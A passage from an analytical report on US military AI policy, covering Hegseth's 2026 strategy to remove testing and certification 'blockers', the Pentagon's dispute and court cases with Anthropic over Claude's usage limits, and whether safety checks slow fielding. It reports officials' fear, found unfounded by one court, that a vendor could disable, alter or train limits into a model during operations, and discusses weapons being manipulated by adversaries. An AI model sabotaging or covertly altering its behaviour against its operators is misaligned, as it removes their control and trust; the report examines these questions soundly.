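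This helps explain why the commissioners could favour an unverifiable pledge on nuclear launches while rejecting an unverifiable ban on autonomous weapons. A government that keeps a human in charge of nuclear weapons loses little even if its rival cheats, whereas giving up a useful drone could make it lose a battle. A ban limited to especially dangerous weapons of little military value would be easier to accept but would prevent less harm.

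### Replies to the argument

Many limits on autonomous weapons are worth having whatever China does. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot batteries mistook a British jet and a US Navy jet for enemy missiles over Iraq and shot them down, killing three airmen. Testing and human judgment are meant to prevent such mistakes, which would be just as harmful if China's standards were lower.

In a June 2026 letter about the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, similarly treated competition as a reason to keep safeguards. He asked the Pentagon how it would balance fast adoption against the risk that adversaries might manipulate weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths, and whether adversaries might exploit accidents to turn allies against hosting American forces (Gallego 2026). This argument doesn't justify every rule, though. Requiring a human to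 approve each shot could leave a ship defenseless against a large missile attack, which is one reason the directive doesn't do so.

China's vagueness is also a reason to ask what it would accept. American diplomats could ask whether China would ban a weapon that chooses its own targets even if an operator can call it back, whether it would restrict development as well as use, and whether it would publish its own review procedures. Asking would not oblige the United States to give up any weapon, and the commissioners themselves recommended talks. They noted that China had resisted a regular security dialogue for nearly a decade but had recently shown more interest in discussing military AI.

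China could use such talks to look cooperative while it builds the weapons under discussion. That risk is smaller if the United States keeps its own programs going until it has an agreement it can verify. The two-year UN process gives both governments a chance to state specific positions. If China insisted that a ban cover only weapons that meet all five of its 2018 conditions, that would be much better evidence than existed in 2021 that it will not accept a meaningful limit.

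## How is competition with China used against safety checks inside the US military?

Pentagon leaders have defended faster approval of military AI by citing a race with adversaries, but they have offered little public evidence that safety checks were slowing approval. When they cut back those checks in 2025 and 2026, they seldom named China and talked more about waste, bureaucracy and who should control military software. The argument from competition holds only if the checks slow the American military in ways that matter, and if that delay does more harm than the checks prevent.

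### Fewer testers

Congress created the Pentagon's office for operational testing in 1983 to check independently whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He expected to save more than $300 million a year and said some of the office's work was redundant and slowed the fielding of weapons.

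Those reasons concern the Pentagon's own efficiency and don't depend on whether China has military AI. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that such a small staff might be unable to oversee important programs.

The cut may not save time. Federal law still requires operational tests before the Pentagon puts a major weapon into full production, so half as many people now have much the same duties. They may review programs less thoroughly or take longer to do it.

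### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He wanted the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to make this a primary criterion when buying them. He gave seven leading projects six months to produce a first demonstration. One is developing AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

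Hegseth's list of "blockers" to remove included testing, certification and authorizations to operate, which are the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. It also included obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. In a speech that month, he said of such blockers, "we are blowing up these barriers", according to The Washington Times (2026).

The strategy set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into a statute. The board cannot waive the operational tests that Congress requires, but on a plain reading it could waive parts of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, because the directive is not a statute. Hegseth does not mention the directive.

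He ordered officials to use only models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave them 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

In the most disputed sentence, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means making a system behave as the people responsible for it intend. Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon now measures success by how quickly it adopts technology, not by reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also ordered officials to measure how much AI helps with missions. However, he did not ask them to report how often it makes mistakes.

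The strategy does not mention China. Hegseth wrote about "adversaries" and "the enemy", and said the United States already had a lead over them, including in combat data "that no other military can replicate". A country with a lead can still lose it, but it has less reason to accept avoidable errors than a country that is behind.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, soon became the main test of the "any lawful use" rule. Its dispute with the Pentagon had begun in the fall of 2025, when officials asked it to drop all its limits on military use. The company dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

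Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that today's frontier models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons", as quoted in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service brief by Harris and Cho. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept Anthropic's limits.

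On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier could have a veto over the military. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both essential and a danger to national security.

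Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. He also said no military contractor could do any business with the company. Officials had used such powers against foreign firms before, but this was the first known use against an American one.

The Pentagon was still seeking a deal. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) cites an unnamed source as saying that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was on the phone offering terms as Hegseth posted his announcement. The formal designation is dated March 3, and on March 4 Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close". Another source told Axios that the Pentagon had quickly turned to OpenAI, although OpenAI had similar red lines. If so, Anthropic's limits alone do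 not explain the punishment, though the two companies' terms may have differed in important ways.

#### Two court rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in that case on August 27, finding that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing them.

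Lin also found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on an error. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once it was running on the military's systems, and the government dropped that part of its case. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), Lin thought the company could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if officials had given it a chance to respond.

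On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in that case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train limits into a future model. It had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why", according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

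The different definitions explain much of the disagreement, but the judges also differed on why the government acted against Anthropic. Lin thought it was because of the company's public criticism, while the appeals majority thought it was because the company refused a contract term. Neither court had to decide whether the limits would hurt the United States in a conflict with China.

#### Removal, reversal and removal again

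In March the Pentagon's chief information officer told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons and missile defense, and that only she could grant exceptions. A week after Lin temporarily blocked the ban, the chief information officer reissued the order with a new deadline of September 29 and without the words "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

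On July 9 the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every Anthropic product in their systems by August 1 and remove it by September 1, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Within about a month, contractors heard they could ignore the instruction for now, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The article gives no official reason for the change, but reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had kept using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in American systems, and that tests of Mythos against protected foreign networks were under way.

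The appeals ruling let the Pentagon finish the removal. A spokesperson later told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On November 20 Michael said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk because of its terms of service (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He said those terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader set of restrictions than the two limits in the court's account of the negotiations. He also described the halt more narrowly than the spokesperson had, saying the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the tasks Anthropic refused to allow.

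### What each side said about China

In the posts announcing the ban, Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to dictate how the military fights and did not mention China. In March the Pentagon said the dispute was about "one fundamental principle", its freedom to use technology for all lawful purposes, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). However, Michael said in an interview the day before the deadline that the military had to be ready for what China was doing.

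In his February 26 statement, Amodei defended Anthropic's loyalty by pointing out that the company had given up revenue when it refused to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is evidence about Anthropic's attitude to China, but not about whether its two limits were wise.

Some of the company's defenders argued that the ban would help America's rivals. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, called it "a gift to our adversaries". Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that treating American AI companies this way was "a strategic gift to Beijing". A former senior official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". Someone could accept these arguments for keeping a useful supplier and still want the supplier to drop its limits.

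A group of former officials, including retired Air Force, Army and Navy leaders, came closer to defending the limits themselves. In a letter quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), they wrote that the supply chain risk label existed to keep out companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow". They called its use against an American firm for refusing to remove safeguards a "category error".

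| Decision | Main reason officials gave | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing office cut, May 2025 | Redundant work, savings and speed | Not a main reason |
| AI strategy, January 2026 | A race with adversaries | Implied but not named |
| Ban on Anthropic, February and March 2026 | Control over military decisions; distrust of the company | Absent from the announcements; raised by Michael in an interview |
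| Trump's memorandum on national security AI, June 2026 | Bureaucracy, and competitors with fewer scruples | Implied but not named |

In his June memorandum, Trump also tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that "repeatedly limit government use of their technology", according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026). This makes the Pentagon's position in the Anthropic dispute a general rule, which applies whether or not a company's limit affects competition with China.

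### Do the checks delay fielding?

Hegseth's strategy does not name any AI system that testing or a human control rule delayed, or estimate how much time the military lost. The public evidence consists of a few cases, and in most of them something else caused the delay.

The military used Claude with Anthropic's limits in force, including on classified government networks. The company also spent 18 months going through vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance, a security check that has little to do with whether a model is safe to put in a weapon.

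Security approvals may be the most promising place to save time. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) calls faster accreditation the decisive part of the January strategy. Hegseth wants military offices to accept one another's approvals so developers don't have to repeat the process for each network. This could save months without lowering the standard.

Approval is already quick in some cases. An unnamed official quoted in the ChinaTechNews article said the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini model within four days of its commercial release. The official did not say which tests the model had passed, and the new strategy may have shortened those tests.

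Other delays have nothing to do with checks. The Cipher Brief reports that funding did not follow the January strategy. Poor data and old equipment also slow programs. Aaron Estes named both among the Pentagon's main obstacles, along with accountability and the ability to audit a system, which are checks. Removing Anthropic's software was slow too. The Air Force took about seven weeks to turn the Pentagon's April order into its own order, which was less than a page long.

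Outside AI, the Army declared its first battery of Dark Eagle hypersonic missiles fielded without waiting for the testing office's assessment. Aborted flight tests had delayed the missile earlier, but without those tests the Army might have given soldiers a weapon that didn't work.

Removing a check saves time only if nothing else would have caused the same wait. Suppose a planning program needs 14 months to connect to classified data. Security approval takes nine months and happens during the same period. Two months of testing follow, so the whole process takes 16 months. Cutting the security approval to one month saves no time, because the data work still takes 14. Cancelling the testing saves two months, an eighth of the total.

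A test can also save time by catching a fault early. Suppose the fault takes four months to fix before fielding, but puts the program out of use for 12 months if soldiers discover it later. If p is the probability of such a fault and the test always finds it, the average time lost is

with the test: 2 + 4p months

without the test: 12p months

The test saves time on average when p is above 25 percent. Below that, it adds time and needs another justification, such as preventing deaths. The numbers are invented, but the Pentagon could replace them with real ones. Hegseth has ordered monthly reports on how quickly the leading projects deploy software, which could show how long each stage takes.

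### Is lost speed worse than the harm?

Officials have a good case for speed in some areas. AI models improve so fast that a long approval process can leave soldiers with an old model that makes more mistakes than the new one. People in the Trump administration believe the American lead over China is about six months, so in cyber operations a long review could use up most of that lead. Michael has also argued that the Pentagon used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

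They also have a strong argument about authority. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and a military that depends on one supplier has reason to worry about what that supplier might refuse to do. Michael said he wanted to use AI "without having to call [Amodei] for permission" to shoot down drone swarms that would kill Americans, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic's AI*. In court he said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company for an exception to its limits.

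The drone example is weaker than it sounds, because warships have for decades had automatic guns that shoot down missiles without a language model. Anthropic also had no technical way to see or block what the Pentagon did with Claude, so an officer under attack would not have had to wait for the company to unlock anything. The officer might still have broken a contract, which is a fair reason for the Pentagon to want different terms or another supplier, but it does not require a ban on the company's other business with military contractors.

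A capable enemy can also be a reason for more testing. Estes told The Cipher Brief that military AI has to work despite "deception, adversarial manipulation" and broken communications. A model that works in an office may fail when China tries to fool it, and commanders need to find that out before a war. Senator Ruben Gallego made a similar point in his June letter about autonomous weapons.

Congress has treated competition with China as a reason for caution as well as speed. In its defense law for fiscal 2026, it banned the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's models and told officials to create a common framework for assessing AI across the department.

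Under the earlier rule for uncertain threats, the right balance depends on how much harm an error would do. An officer can correct most mistakes made by a program that drafts supply reports, so a long review would probably do more harm than good. But if a program selects targets, one mistake could kill civilians or American soldiers, and nobody can reverse that. Hegseth doesn't distinguish between these uses in his sentence about imperfect alignment.
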